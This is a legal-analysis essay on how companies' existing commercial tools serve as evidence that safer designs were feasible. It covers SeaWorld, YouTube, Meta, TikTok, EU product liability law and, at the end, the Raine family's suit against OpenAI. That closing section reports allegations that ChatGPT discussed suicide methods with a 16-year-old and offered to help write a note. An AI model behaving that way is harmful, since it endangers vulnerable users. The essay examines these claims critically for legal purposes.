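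Most of the evidence on feasibility dated from after Brancheau's death. SeaWorld stopped trainers from swimming with any of its killer whales during shows, and it moved those working with Tilikum ten feet away or behind a Plexiglas barrier. OSHA wanted similar protection for trainers who worked with the other whales. In a decision published by the Department of Labor, the hearing judge found this technologically feasible because SeaWorld had been doing it since the day Brancheau died, and economically feasible because nobody had produced evidence that the changes had reduced SeaWorld's profits. Rogers agreed. SeaWorld only had to extend its precautions with Tilikum to the other whales and keep them in place.

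This was a much shorter step than going from a lyrics scanner to a suicide detector, because SeaWorld's barriers already protected trainers from a killer whale during shows. A chatbot company would be in a similar position if it scanned teenagers' conversations, but not adults', for signs of suicide. It could hardly testify that nobody can detect such messages, though it might still object that scanning adults' conversations would produce more false positives or intrude on their privacy.

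At the hearing, SeaWorld did not argue that barriers were infeasible. In an injury suit in federal court, leaving feasibility undisputed might well have kept the new barriers out of evidence under Rule 407, which limits the use of safety measures taken after an accident. Rogers's opinion doesn't mention the rule. But OSHA had to prove feasibility whether or not SeaWorld contested it, and the agency wanted to change how SeaWorld ran future shows, so the company's current practice was relevant.

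Precautions SeaWorld took after Brancheau's death are weaker evidence of what it could have done before. Rogers also pointed out that SeaWorld had suspended swimming after earlier incidents, including one in 2009 when one of its whales killed a trainer at a Spanish park. Those suspensions came before Brancheau's death but are less relevant to it, because she was on a platform and not swimming. But keeping people ten feet from a pool requires no new technology, so the timing matters far less here than it did for the boat's kill switch in *Boatland*.

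SeaWorld's main defence was that it didn't need barriers because it had trained its whales to behave predictably. One of its managers put the whales' predictability at more than 98%. He multiplied 20 whales by ten sessions a day over 22 years to get about 1.6 million interactions, and compared that with 12 reported injuries. The hearing judge gave this figure no weight. It counted moving a whale to a back pool the same as a 20-minute show, depended on trainers reporting their own incidents, and left out Brancheau's death. An AI company could make the same mistake by reporting how rarely its chatbot responds dangerously across all conversations, when most are about homework or recipes.

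The whales had also ignored SeaWorld's emergency signals in the incidents where the signals were most needed. After a 2004 attack, a manager wrote, "I don't recall any whale responding to any hand slap". OSHA had to prove that the existing precautions were inadequate, and SeaWorld's own reports provided much of the evidence.

### Was it still the same show?

SeaWorld also argued that ending close contact would change the nature of a trainer's job. This resembles the product liability question of whether a safer design would spoil what people buy the product for. Rogers thought the barriers left the business essentially intact. Tilikum could still do almost everything it had done before, and SeaWorld told the court that it did not need audiences to think the trainers were in danger.

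Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He argued that an employer cannot "feasibly" eliminate a hazard that is intrinsic to the normal activities of its industry. He relied on *Pelron*, a 1986 decision in which the commission that reviews OSHA's citations threw out one against a chemical manufacturer, observing that some industrial activities are dangerous by their nature. Kavanaugh considered close contact with whales part of what SeaWorld sold, as tackling is part of American football. The government answered that SeaWorld could stay in business without close contact. Kavanaugh replied that the National Football League could also ban tackling, yet the government insisted it had no power to require that.

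Rogers said SeaWorld had raised the football comparison too late and that the court had to rule only on one company's whale shows. She read *Pelron* as protecting employers from citations for dangers they cannot prevent, but SeaWorld controlled when and how its trainers met the whales.

Her answer was enough to decide the case, but Kavanaugh's point about football is a good one. A company that stays in business after adding a safeguard has shown that it can afford the safeguard, but not that customers are getting the same product. SeaWorld's curator of animal training testified that the sight of people in the water with killer whales moved audiences deeply, and the company had given this up only after a death. The barriers are therefore better evidence that protection was affordable than that the show was still as good. SeaWorld could have strengthened its case with evidence of falling attendance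 or complaints from visitors, but the hearing judge found no evidence of any financial loss.

The decision's reach is also limited, because the D.C. Circuit asked only whether a reasonable mind could accept the evidence as adequate. Another hearing judge might have weighed the same evidence differently and also been upheld on appeal. The fine was $7,000. OSHA had proposed $70,000 for a wilful violation, but the hearing judge found no evidence that SeaWorld knew it was breaking the law or was plainly indifferent to its employees' safety.

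OSHA has since moved toward the dissent. In July 2025, it proposed in *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* to stop using the clause against risky activities that are integral to a professional or performance-based occupation, if the employer cannot remove the hazard without "fundamentally altering" the activity. OSHA estimated that this would affect only about 1,500 employees. Critics in The Regulatory Review fear that other industries will ask for the same exemption (*Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law*).

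Existing precautions would still matter under the proposed wording, because a park that has run its shows from behind barriers for years would struggle to argue that barriers fundamentally alter them. But OSHA gave marine shows as an example of the work it had in mind, so it may not expect anyone to examine the evidence that closely.

### What YouTube told the toy companies

In 2019 American regulators used YouTube's sales pitches as evidence against it, to try to prove what the company knew. They weren't trying to prove what it could build, so the case is little help in deciding whether a safer design was feasible.

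The case concerned the rule that implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Under the rule, websites directed at children must notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Personal information includes cookies that track a user across websites for advertising. The rule also covers other companies, such as advertising networks, if they have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting personal information from users of a site directed at children.

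The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and New York's attorney general alleged that YouTube, which said it was a site for a general audience, had been promoting its popularity with children to potential advertisers. It told Mattel, the maker of Barbie, that it was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11 against top TV channels". It told Hasbro, which makes My Little Pony, that it was the "#1 website regularly visited by kids". Yet according to the complaint, YouTube told an advertising company that it had no users under 13 and that its channels therefore did not need to comply with the rule.

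These statements are embarrassing in the same way as Yahoo's remarks about its "crude technology", but they are incomplete evidence of knowledge. According to the law firm Fenwick, the complaint did not allege that YouTube as a whole was directed at children. The regulators alleged actual knowledge that certain channels were, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explains. Boasting about a young audience doesn't show knowledge of a particular channel, just as eBay's general awareness of counterfeits did not show knowledge of a particular listing.

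The regulators had better evidence that YouTube knew some of its videos were for children. Several channel owners had told YouTube that theirs were. YouTube's rating system had identified some videos as directed at children, and its staff had reviewed children's videos by hand to choose some for a separate app, YouTube Kids. The advertising pitches made it harder to believe that YouTube had overlooked all this.

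The rating system is also some evidence of capability, since it shows that YouTube could separate at least some children's videos from the rest. It doesn't show that YouTube could tell whether a particular viewer was a child, because adults and children watch some of the same videos. That question arises more directly for platforms that estimate their users' ages.

Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million, with $136 million going to the FTC and $34 million to New York. The case ended in a negotiated judgment, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment* (2019), so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC's commissioners had voted three to two to bring the case and settle it on those terms.

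The settlement required YouTube to build a system in which channel owners declare that their videos are for children, and to tell those owners that the rule may apply to them. It did not require a classifier to detect children's videos, so nobody had to prove that one would work. Regulators can often accept a simpler measure like this.

### Europe's new test for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. Member states must write it into their own law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market from that day onward. (The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on the day itself under neither law. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.)

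The directive defines software as a product, so the family in the chatbot example would not have to argue about whether an app counts as one, unlike the family suing Character.AI in Florida. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business. Claimants can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect" or than the law requires. This is closer to California's consumer-expectation test than to the American Law Institute's § 2(b), and the directive does not list a reasonable alternative design among the things a claimant must prove. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable uses and the specific needs of the people it is meant for, so a chatbot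 sold to teenagers might have to be safer than one sold to accountants.

Evidence of a commercial capability can still help a claimant meet this test. People are probably entitled to expect more from a company that can easily provide more, though the directive doesn't say so. It does say that a product is not defective for the "sole reason" that a better one is already on the market or arrives later. American courts took a similar view in cases about the Volkswagen microbus and the bullet-resistant vest. A claimant may therefore point to a better product, but needs other evidence too.

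The directive may differ most from American law on timing. Under it, a court can consider when the product first went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, when it left that control. The Texas statute also refers to the time when a product leaves the maker's control, but the directive adds that a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can update it, so it keeps control. If it launches the chatbot in 2027 and a lyrics scanner in 2028, and a user dies in 2029, the scanner is relevant even though it did not exist at launch. If the defect is the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety" that was within the company's control, the company can't escape liability by showing that the chatbot was safe when it launched.

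### Getting the evidence, and what happens without it

Claimants often know that a company has some technology but not how well it works. The directive lets them ask the court to order disclosure if they present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The company must then hand over relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. Courts must consider trade secrets and may order steps to keep them confidential. They may also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which could be important when the evidence is a database of test results.

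A publicly known commercial use could be most valuable at this early stage. The family might not know whether the chatbot company ever tested a suicide detector. But if the company has told music publishers that it scans every conversation for lyrics, the family has a good argument that a safer product was at least plausible. They could then ask for the scanner's error rates and any internal estimate of the cost of adapting it. Those documents might also help the company, for example by showing that its engineers tried and failed to adapt the scanner.

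Normally the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The court must presume a defect, however, in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

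A further presumption covers complicated products. It applies if the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the case after disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant must also show that a defect is likely, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The court must then presume whichever of these the claimant could not fully prove, and the company may rebut the presumption.

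"Likely" has to mean something less than ordinary proof, or the presumption would be useless, but courts will have to decide how much less. The lyrics scanner could help the family meet that lower standard, and the company would then have to explain why detecting suicidal messages is harder. This resembles the manufacturer's burden in *Barker*, but a claimant in California only has to show that the design caused the injury, while a European claimant must also show excessive difficulty and a likely defect. A family that obtains clear internal documents may not qualify for the presumption, but it may not need it.

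The presumption can also cover causation, which is often the hardest part of a case about a missing detector. The family would not have to prove exactly what would have happened if the company had flagged their son's messages, but they would still need some evidence that flagging them would likely have helped, and the lyrics scanner provides none.

### "Nobody could have known"

The directive keeps a defence based on the state of scientific and technical knowledge, which at first seems to answer the argument from commercial capability. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of knowledge when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer controlled it.

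This defence applies when nobody could have discovered the defect, and being unable to fix a known defect is not enough. It could cover a drug side effect that no available test would have revealed, but it wouldn't help a chatbot company that knew people were writing about suicide and says only that it had no reliable way to detect them. That company would have to argue instead that users were not entitled to expect such detection. Because the standard is objective, it also doesn't help a company to show that it never looked for the problem.

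Evidence about the danger itself is therefore more useful against this defence than evidence of a commercial capability. A published study of suicidal users would probably defeat the defence even if the company had never built a classifier. A lyrics scanner would help defeat it only if the scanner had also revealed the danger, perhaps because people reviewing its alarms kept finding messages about suicide.

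Some claimants will not face this defence, because a member state may keep existing rules that hold manufacturers liable for defects nobody could have discovered. It may also introduce such rules for particular kinds of product if they serve the public interest and are proportionate.

### Statutes written for AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires some safeguards only as far as they are technically feasible. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants, to use design and development to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify, as far as "technically feasible". Article 50 requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be as effective and reliable as is technically feasible, taking into account its cost, the limits of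 each type of content and the state of the art.

An existing commercial use is especially strong evidence under Article 50 because it can be almost identical to the use the article requires. If a company already puts an invisible mark in its images to keep them out of its own training data, it could hardly tell a regulator that marking images is technically impossible. It might still argue that the mark disappears when someone crops the image, which matters much more for exposing fakes than for filtering training data. The company would also need different evidence for text, which has far less room for a hidden mark.

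Article 9 is less likely to help the chatbot family, because an ordinary chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system. Where the article does apply, it could support a claim for compensation, because the European Union directive requires courts to presume a defect if a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. A claimant might therefore establish this presumption by proving that a high-risk system lacked a technically feasible safeguard.

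In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Dick Durbin (Democrat) introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, after a hearing on the harms of chatbots. According to Product Law Perspective, the bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to bring product liability claims over the harm they cause. That would remove the threshold argument, which companies can still raise in state-law cases, that an AI system is not a product. The bill would not by itself settle whether a tool that scans for song lyrics can be adapted to detect suicide risk, so a jury would still have to decide that.

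California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, rely on disclosure and set no feasibility standard for safeguards. They require the largest AI developers to publish frameworks describing how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. Under the California law, a developer must follow its published framework but largely chooses which safeguards to include. That law also focuses on catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it would not cover one user's suicide.

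Claimants could still use these frameworks as evidence in injury cases. If a developer writes that it runs classifiers on every conversation to catch people seeking help with biological weapons, a claimant can quote that as proof that it can scan every conversation. The claimant would still have to show that a classifier could also recognise suicidal messages. Developers may respond by describing their safeguards in less detail.

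## What have advertising and age-estimation systems proved in cases against social media firms?

In 2020 somebody at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wrote an internal memo about software that predicts when two accounts belong to the same person. Meta used this "soft-matching" for advertising, which the memo's writer thought would be "difficult to defend" unless the company also used the matches to keep out children under 13, whom its rules exclude. This is a clear example of the argument from commercial capability.

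The states that obtained the memo wanted to use it for the narrower purpose of proving that Meta knew about particular children, as regulators had tried to do with YouTube in 2019.

### Matching accounts at Meta

Twenty-nine states sued Meta in the US District Court for the Northern District of California under their consumer protection laws and the same children's privacy law that regulators used against YouTube. Meta argued that its platforms were for a general audience and that it had no "actual knowledge" of collecting data from children under 13. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reviewed the evidence in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (29 June 2026).

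Meta can connect accounts in two ways. Users "hard-link" accounts through a settings page, and Meta's software "soft-matches" accounts that probably have the same owner. Both methods let Meta apply what it believes about one account to another, though neither estimates age. If Meta disabled a girl's Facebook account because she appeared to be 11, for example, a match could lead it to her Instagram account. The states said Meta had chosen not to use these connections this way.

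The memo supports a more limited claim than the one critics often make, that platforms work out children's ages to sell advertising and then ignore the answer. Meta was using the software to recognise people, and the protective use also needed a reliable age for the first account. The errors compound, so if Meta is right about the first account's age 80% of the time and about the match 90% of the time, it will be right about both only about 72% of the time.

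According to the memo, Meta had "deprioritized" enforcement against under-13s because knowing about them and doing nothing put its legal compliance at risk, which "incentivizes not knowing". The states called this wilful blindness, which the law treats as actual knowledge. This explanation is damaging evidence of motive, but it doesn't show whether the software worked.

Meta replied that a hard link between accounts shows only that people know each other or share a login, as when a parent links accounts to keep an eye on a teenager. It said soft-matching was probabilistic and not accurate for individual users. The states pointed to a document indicating that in certain contexts Meta disabled accounts matched with more than 99% confidence. Meta answered that the software was that accurate only in limited situations.

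That document made it hard for Meta to argue that a match was never good enough to act on. It also meant the states could not say that Meta used matching only for advertising, and the judge herself listed matching among the ways Meta had found underage users. The remaining dispute was over how often Meta acted on a match and how confident it needed to be before doing so.

Gonzalez Rogers left that dispute for trial, but she ruled that Meta had not notified parents or obtained their consent. That was hardly in doubt, because Meta argued that it didn't have to. She also rejected Meta's argument that it could freely use a child's data if it learned the child's age only after collecting the data. A company has to collect some data before it can work out a user's age, so Meta's reading would have deprived the law of much of its effect.

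Other documents showed interest in children as a market. One put the number of Americans under 13 visiting Facebook's website at about 5 million a month and described Google+, then a rival, as "way behind in this segment". The judge thought such evidence could help prove that parts of the platforms were directed at children. But a count of visitors under 13 is poor evidence that Meta could have removed them.

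### TikTok's reviewers

The US Department of Justice (2024) filed a complaint against TikTok and its parent, ByteDance, on 2 August 2024. According to the FTC's summary of the allegations, TikTok's policy as of 2020 was to keep accounts it knew belonged to children under 13 unless the child had explicitly admitted their age and the account met other rigid conditions. Human reviewers allegedly spent an average of five to seven seconds on each account. TikTok allegedly kept collecting these children's data, including data that let it target advertising to them.

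Some of the most damaging messages came from an executive responsible for child safety. Parents who reported a child's account to TikTok received a standard reply asking for more details. According to K-12 Dive, the executive asked why the company needed more when it already had the username, the name of the person reporting it and the child's age. The executive warned that if the parent did not write back, "then we have actual knowledge of underage user and took no action!"

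When a parent gave TikTok a child's username and age, the company could find the child without a classifier. The parent's report is better evidence of knowledge than anything in Meta's memo, and it barely depends on technology.

TikTok had software that estimated users' ages. The New York Times reported in August 2020 that the company's internal data classified more than a third of its 49 million daily American users as 14 or younger. Its methods included analysing faces in profile pictures and comparing users' activity. But that age band combined children under 13, whom TikTok had to exclude, with 13- and 14-year-olds, whom it could lawfully admit. Reviewers could not have used even a perfect classifier for that band to decide whether to close a given account, though they could have used it to pick out accounts that needed more than seven seconds of review.

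Legal Examiner's *How Can TikTok Tell How Old a User Is* reports a $400 million TikTok settlement. If the settlement ends the federal case, no court will decide whether the allegations were true.

### An estimate that suits advertisers

As with Yahoo's banners, the companies' best defence is that closing accounts requires more accuracy than advertising does. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 2 million belong to children under 13, and a classifier finds 90% of the children but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. It flags 1.8 million children and 2.94 million other people. Children hold 38% of the flagged accounts, compared with 2% of all accounts, which is excellent for selecting an advertising audience. But if the platform closed every flagged account, 62% of the closures would be mistakes.

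Meta had evidence of this problem in its own operations. When a user changes their date of birth to one that makes them under 13, Meta disables (or "checkpoints") the account. An employee reported that about 70% of these accounts seemed to be involved in fraud, and that their owners wanted Meta to delete the evidence. Meta also said that attackers got other people's accounts disabled. Advertising results would not have revealed either problem.

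Human reviewers made mistakes too. At times Meta told them to checkpoint an account if a quarter to a half of its photos featured one child and fewer than three showed any given teenager or adult. Under that rule, a father who posted pictures of his baby but never appeared in them could have his account checkpointed. Reviewers also had instructions to checkpoint accounts when unsure.

However, these mistakes do not excuse inaction. As Gonzalez Rogers noted about the changed birthdays, Meta did not claim that all of those accounts were fraudulent. Checkpointing is also reversible, because the owner has 30 days to prove that they are at least 13 before Meta schedules the account for deletion. Most people who are wrongly flagged just have to show identification, but those who have no suitable document, or who don't notice in time, may lose years of photographs and messages.

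Showing identification also reduces privacy. An adult who uses Instagram under a false name to escape a violent former partner may reasonably not want to send Meta a passport, and a platform that checks everyone has to collect sensitive documents from millions of adults to find a much smaller number of children. This is a strong argument against universal identity checks but a much weaker one against using matches that Meta has already made for advertising, since the company has already done the intrusive part and only the people it flags would have to give it anything new.

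A milder response can also justify a lower threshold for acting on an age estimate. In 2024, Meta launched Teen Accounts, which apply protections automatically. An adult mistaken for a teenager loses some features but keeps the account, so Meta can accept more errors. Teen Accounts don't solve the problem of a 10-year-old, whose data Meta may not collect without a parent's consent once it knows the child's age.

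### Two verdicts in two days

Juries in New Mexico and California found against social media companies on 24 and 25 March 2026. Neither verdict established that a company should have used its advertising technology to find children.

New Mexico sued Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act. Newsday reports that the jury agreed Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million, less than a fifth of what the state had asked for. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it avoided suing Meta as a publisher because of Section 230, and focused instead on how the company designed and maintained its products.

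A company can mislead parents about safety even if no safer product was feasible. It can also take unfair advantage of children without having an age-detection tool that it failed to use. Evidence about age inference may have influenced the jurors, but they did not have to accept it to reach their verdict on the grounds they did.

In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. brought an ordinary injury claim, saying that compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms and in failing to warn of the danger. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages.

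K.G.M. said she had started using Instagram at nine, so better age detection might have kept her off it for several years. But her case was mainly about features that encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling. A general finding of negligence doesn't show whether the jurors thought Meta should have detected that she was underage or made the product less absorbing for all users.

The second phase of New Mexico's case was tried in May without a jury. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* quotes his finding that the platforms were a "significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. He also found that they facilitated child sexual exploitation. He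 ordered Meta to establish a $567 million fund, of which $420 million is for treatment, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026).

Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the harm to children to factory pollution. He ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restrict AI chatbots and display warnings. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that the measures cover only children in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for introducing them and that it plans to appeal. To apply the time limit, Meta will have to determine which users are under 18 and which are in New Mexico. In 2000, Yahoo said that a similar task, identifying users by location, was impossible.

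### The settlement with the states

The 29 states' trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, according to the California Attorney General. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had started testifying when Meta settled on 26 August, so the jury never decided whether the account matches gave Meta actual knowledge of child users or whether Meta had deliberately avoided that knowledge.

The settlement extended well beyond those 29 states. China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reports that Meta will pay up to $18 billion over a decade and that a federal judge approved the main agreement. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that New Jersey's attorney general, who helped lead the case, gave a range of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion.

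Meta accepted a hard daily time limit for young users and agreed to stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays. It also promised "robust" age-assurance measures, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Age assurance means checking or estimating someone's age by any method, from an identity document to a classifier. The other promises depend on it, because the time limit will not apply to a teenager whom Meta mistakes for an adult.

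When it announced the deal, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, since teenagers move between dozens of apps a day. That is a sensible point about effectiveness, but the request may also weaken Meta's position in later cases, because the company will struggle to convince a jury that a safeguard is impractical after publicly asking its rivals to adopt it.

Later cases are likely because the settlement leaves open lawsuits by injured individuals and school districts. For someone hurt in 2022, the new age checks come too late to be strong evidence of what Meta could have done at the time, and Rule 407 may exclude them from a federal trial if Meta does not dispute feasibility. If someone is hurt in 2028, the checks will already be in use, so the claimant could ask why they failed but would still have to show that the failure led to the injury.

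### One fraud score, two thresholds

Evidence about scam advertising comes much closer to showing that Meta had a working detector and chose how far to use it. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents describing software that estimated how likely an advertiser was to be committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when the estimated probability was at least 95%. If the estimate was lower but fraud was still likely, Meta let them keep advertising and charged them more.

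In the other cases, a claimant has to argue that a tool built for one task would work for another. Here the software already made the assessment that a protective system would need, for the same advertisers on the same platform. Meta could have banned more of them by lowering its 95% threshold. It could not plausibly say that the technology did not exist or would cost too much to adapt, so the dispute becomes whether 95% was a reasonable threshold.

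Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers suggests how it weighed wrongful bans against missed fraud. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, *H* the harm a fraudster does by staying, and *C* the harm of banning an honest business. A ban does more good than harm when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. When *p* is 95%, the two sides are equal only if *C* is 19 times *H*. A company that bans at 95% and otherwise does nothing is therefore treating one wrongful ban as being as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business, which is hard to defend if *H* includes people losing their savings.

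The calculation assumes that the scores are accurate, meaning that about four in five advertisers scored at 80% are fraudsters. It also leaves out the higher prices, which are the basis of Meta's defence. Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram compete for space in automated auctions. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company charged suspected fraudsters more to make them less likely to win, and that tests had shown fewer scam advertisements and slightly less revenue. If that is right, Meta was using the scores to protect users from advertisers scored below 95% as well as those scored above it.

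Stone's account is plausible but incomplete. Suspected fraudsters who lose the auction reach nobody, but those who pay the higher price and win still reach potential victims, and Meta earns more from those sales than it otherwise would. Meta's total revenue could fall even while some fraudsters paid extra. A court could use Meta's auction records to determine how often each outcome occurred, which would be more useful than arguing about the policy's purpose.

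The documents also included an estimate from late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Stone called the estimate rough and overly inclusive because it included many legitimate advertisements, and said the documents gave a selective view of Meta's work against fraud. He said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Reuters also found that in early 2025 the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone denied that this was a hard limit.

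If there was such a limit, it is relevant to whether Meta's threshold was unreasonable, which is the hardest of the five findings to infer from commercial use. Under the Hand formula, a firm can count lost honest business as part of the burden of a precaution, but probably not lost income from fraud. Otherwise, it would have the least duty to stop the most profitable frauds.

The US Virgin Islands Department of Justice (2025) relied on the leaked documents in a complaint against Meta that December. The complaint calls Meta's safety policies a "public relations smokescreen" and alleges that the company bars its safety staff from adopting any policy that materially affects its profits. To prove these allegations, the territory will need the original documents and a witness who can explain what the score measured. But much of its case is about the gap between what Meta promised and what it did.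 A company that tells users it prohibits fraudulent advertising, while selling space to advertisers it thinks are probably fraudsters, may have misled those users even if 95% was a defensible threshold for a ban.

A person who lost money to one of these advertisements would have more to prove. Meta would presumably invoke Section 230, since somebody else wrote the advertisement. The victim would also need to know how likely Meta had rated that advertiser to be a fraud before the sale. A somewhat lower threshold would have stopped an advertiser rated at 90%, at least until the fraudster opened another account, but no threshold Meta could sensibly have chosen would have stopped one rated at 20%.

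## What do the suits against chatbot makers say about capability already in use?

The case of Matthew and Maria Raine closely resembles that of the family in the running example. The Raines sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against the company. The Raines' lawyers make the lyrics argument almost word for word, saying that ChatGPT refuses requests for song lyrics and film scripts but never stopped a conversation with Adam. The Raines also allege that OpenAI was already running a detector for self-harm, an allegation the imaginary family could not make.

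### The scores

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* for the Raines alleges that OpenAI's moderation system gave every message and uploaded image a probability score in categories such as self-harm, violence and sexual content. The system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user for later conversations, had recorded that he was 16.

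No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the classifier is much better evidence than a lyrics scanner, because OpenAI built it to find self-harm and it scored the messages in dispute. As with Meta's fraud score, the parties would argue over where to set the threshold and what should happen when a message crosses it. A 90% threshold would have flagged 23 of Adam's messages, and a 50% threshold would have flagged 181. These figures cover one teenager, so they don't show how many other users either threshold would have flagged by mistake.

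The family will also need OpenAI's own logs to help show what the company knew while Adam was alive. Their lawyers say the system tracked his crisis "in real-time", but OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so anyone with his saved messages could have scored them with it after his death. Those scores would be good evidence that detection was possible, but they would not prove that OpenAI had them before he died.

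The lawyers' argument is weaker for whole conversations than for single messages. They allege that OpenAI "could perform" an analysis of patterns across conversations, and that this "would have revealed" warning signs in Adam's, but not that OpenAI was already doing such an analysis. The claim still matters, because a tenfold rise in flags over four months is more alarming than almost any single message.

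### The photograph that scored zero

On 11 April 2025, a few hours before his mother found his body, Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph of his preparations for suicide. According to his parents' complaint, OpenAI's moderation tool scored the photograph at 0% for self-harm risk.

The zero score may be the most useful fact in the complaint for OpenAI, because no threshold would have set the detector off at the most dangerous moment, though the family's lawyers present it as one more failure. The family also faces a problem however they describe the detector. If they say that OpenAI had a working detector and ignored it, the company can cite the photograph's score. If they say that the detector was bad, they need evidence that a better one was feasible in April 2025, and the existence of the bad one doesn't provide it. Claimants may plead both, and usually do, but each argument makes the other somewhat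 less credible.

The family can reasonably reply that the high-scoring messages were spread over months, so a safeguard that responded to them could have acted long before Adam sent the photograph. They can also point out that ChatGPT, as well as the moderation tool, was processing what he sent. Minutes after the photograph, once he had explained it in words, ChatGPT replied, "I know what you're asking". It had apparently inferred from the context what the moderation tool had missed in the image. The family would still need an expert to explain how OpenAI could have used the chatbot's ability to interpret a conversation to build a reliable alarm.

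### Detecting the danger and stopping the conversation

The complaint conflates two claims, that OpenAI could detect the danger and that it could refuse or end a conversation. The scores are relevant only to the first. To support the second, the lawyers write that OpenAI "already uses this technology" to block requests for copyrighted material.

"This technology" seems to cover both the moderation system, which sits outside the chatbot and scores what passes through, and the training that teaches the chatbot to decline some requests by itself. The main copyright example looks like a result of training. When a user asks for the full text of *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao, ChatGPT apologises and replies that the book is still under copyright. That reply could come from training alone, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had connected a classifier's score to an automatic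 block.

A better example is Adam's request for a picture of a famous public figure, which ChatGPT refused because the image would break its content policies. The lawyers attribute that refusal to the moderation technology. If they are right, OpenAI had already connected a detector to an automatic response, and the family could ask why it had not done the same for self-harm.

But neither example shows ChatGPT ending a conversation, although the lawyers write that it will "stop the conversation" after a copyright request. The refusal to draw the public figure ended by inviting another request, with "Let me know if there's something else I can assist you with!" No jury would doubt that OpenAI could program a chat to close, but the examples don't show whether closing it would be a good idea.

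### What a refused lyric has in common with a crisis

When ChatGPT refuses to print a lyric, it prevents the harm entirely, because the harm is the copying. But a suicidal teenager is still in danger after the chatbot stops replying. He might put the phone down and wake his parents, or he might decide that he has lost the last listener he had. Clinicians would have to judge which is more likely, and for whom, and a copyright filter provides no evidence either way.

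The comparison works better for a narrower safeguard. ChatGPT could have refused to give Adam dangerous information or encouragement while still talking to him and urging him to get help. Some of the harm here comes from the words themselves, as it does with a lyric. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with their son and offered to help him write a note to his parents. OpenAI has also said, as the complaint notes, that ChatGPT refuses requests for instructions on making poison. That refusal is a closer precedent than refusing to provide lyrics, because it too is meant to prevent physical injury.

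OpenAI made some of these statements at a June 2025 hearing in the copyright litigation against it, where it had good reason to stress how well its safeguards worked. This puts the company in something like Yahoo's position before Judge Gomez. It would be awkward for OpenAI to tell one court that ChatGPT stops when an answer would do harm, and another that ChatGPT could not have been expected to stop. But as with Yahoo's banners, the refusals may work well enough for one purpose and not for the other.

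The complaint describes how OpenAI ranked risks in the Model Spec, its published rules for ChatGPT's behaviour. According to the complaint, under the February 2025 version ChatGPT had to refuse requests for copyrighted material outright, but only had to "take extra care" with suicide and "try" to prevent harm. Jurors would probably remember that contrast longer than any of the scores.

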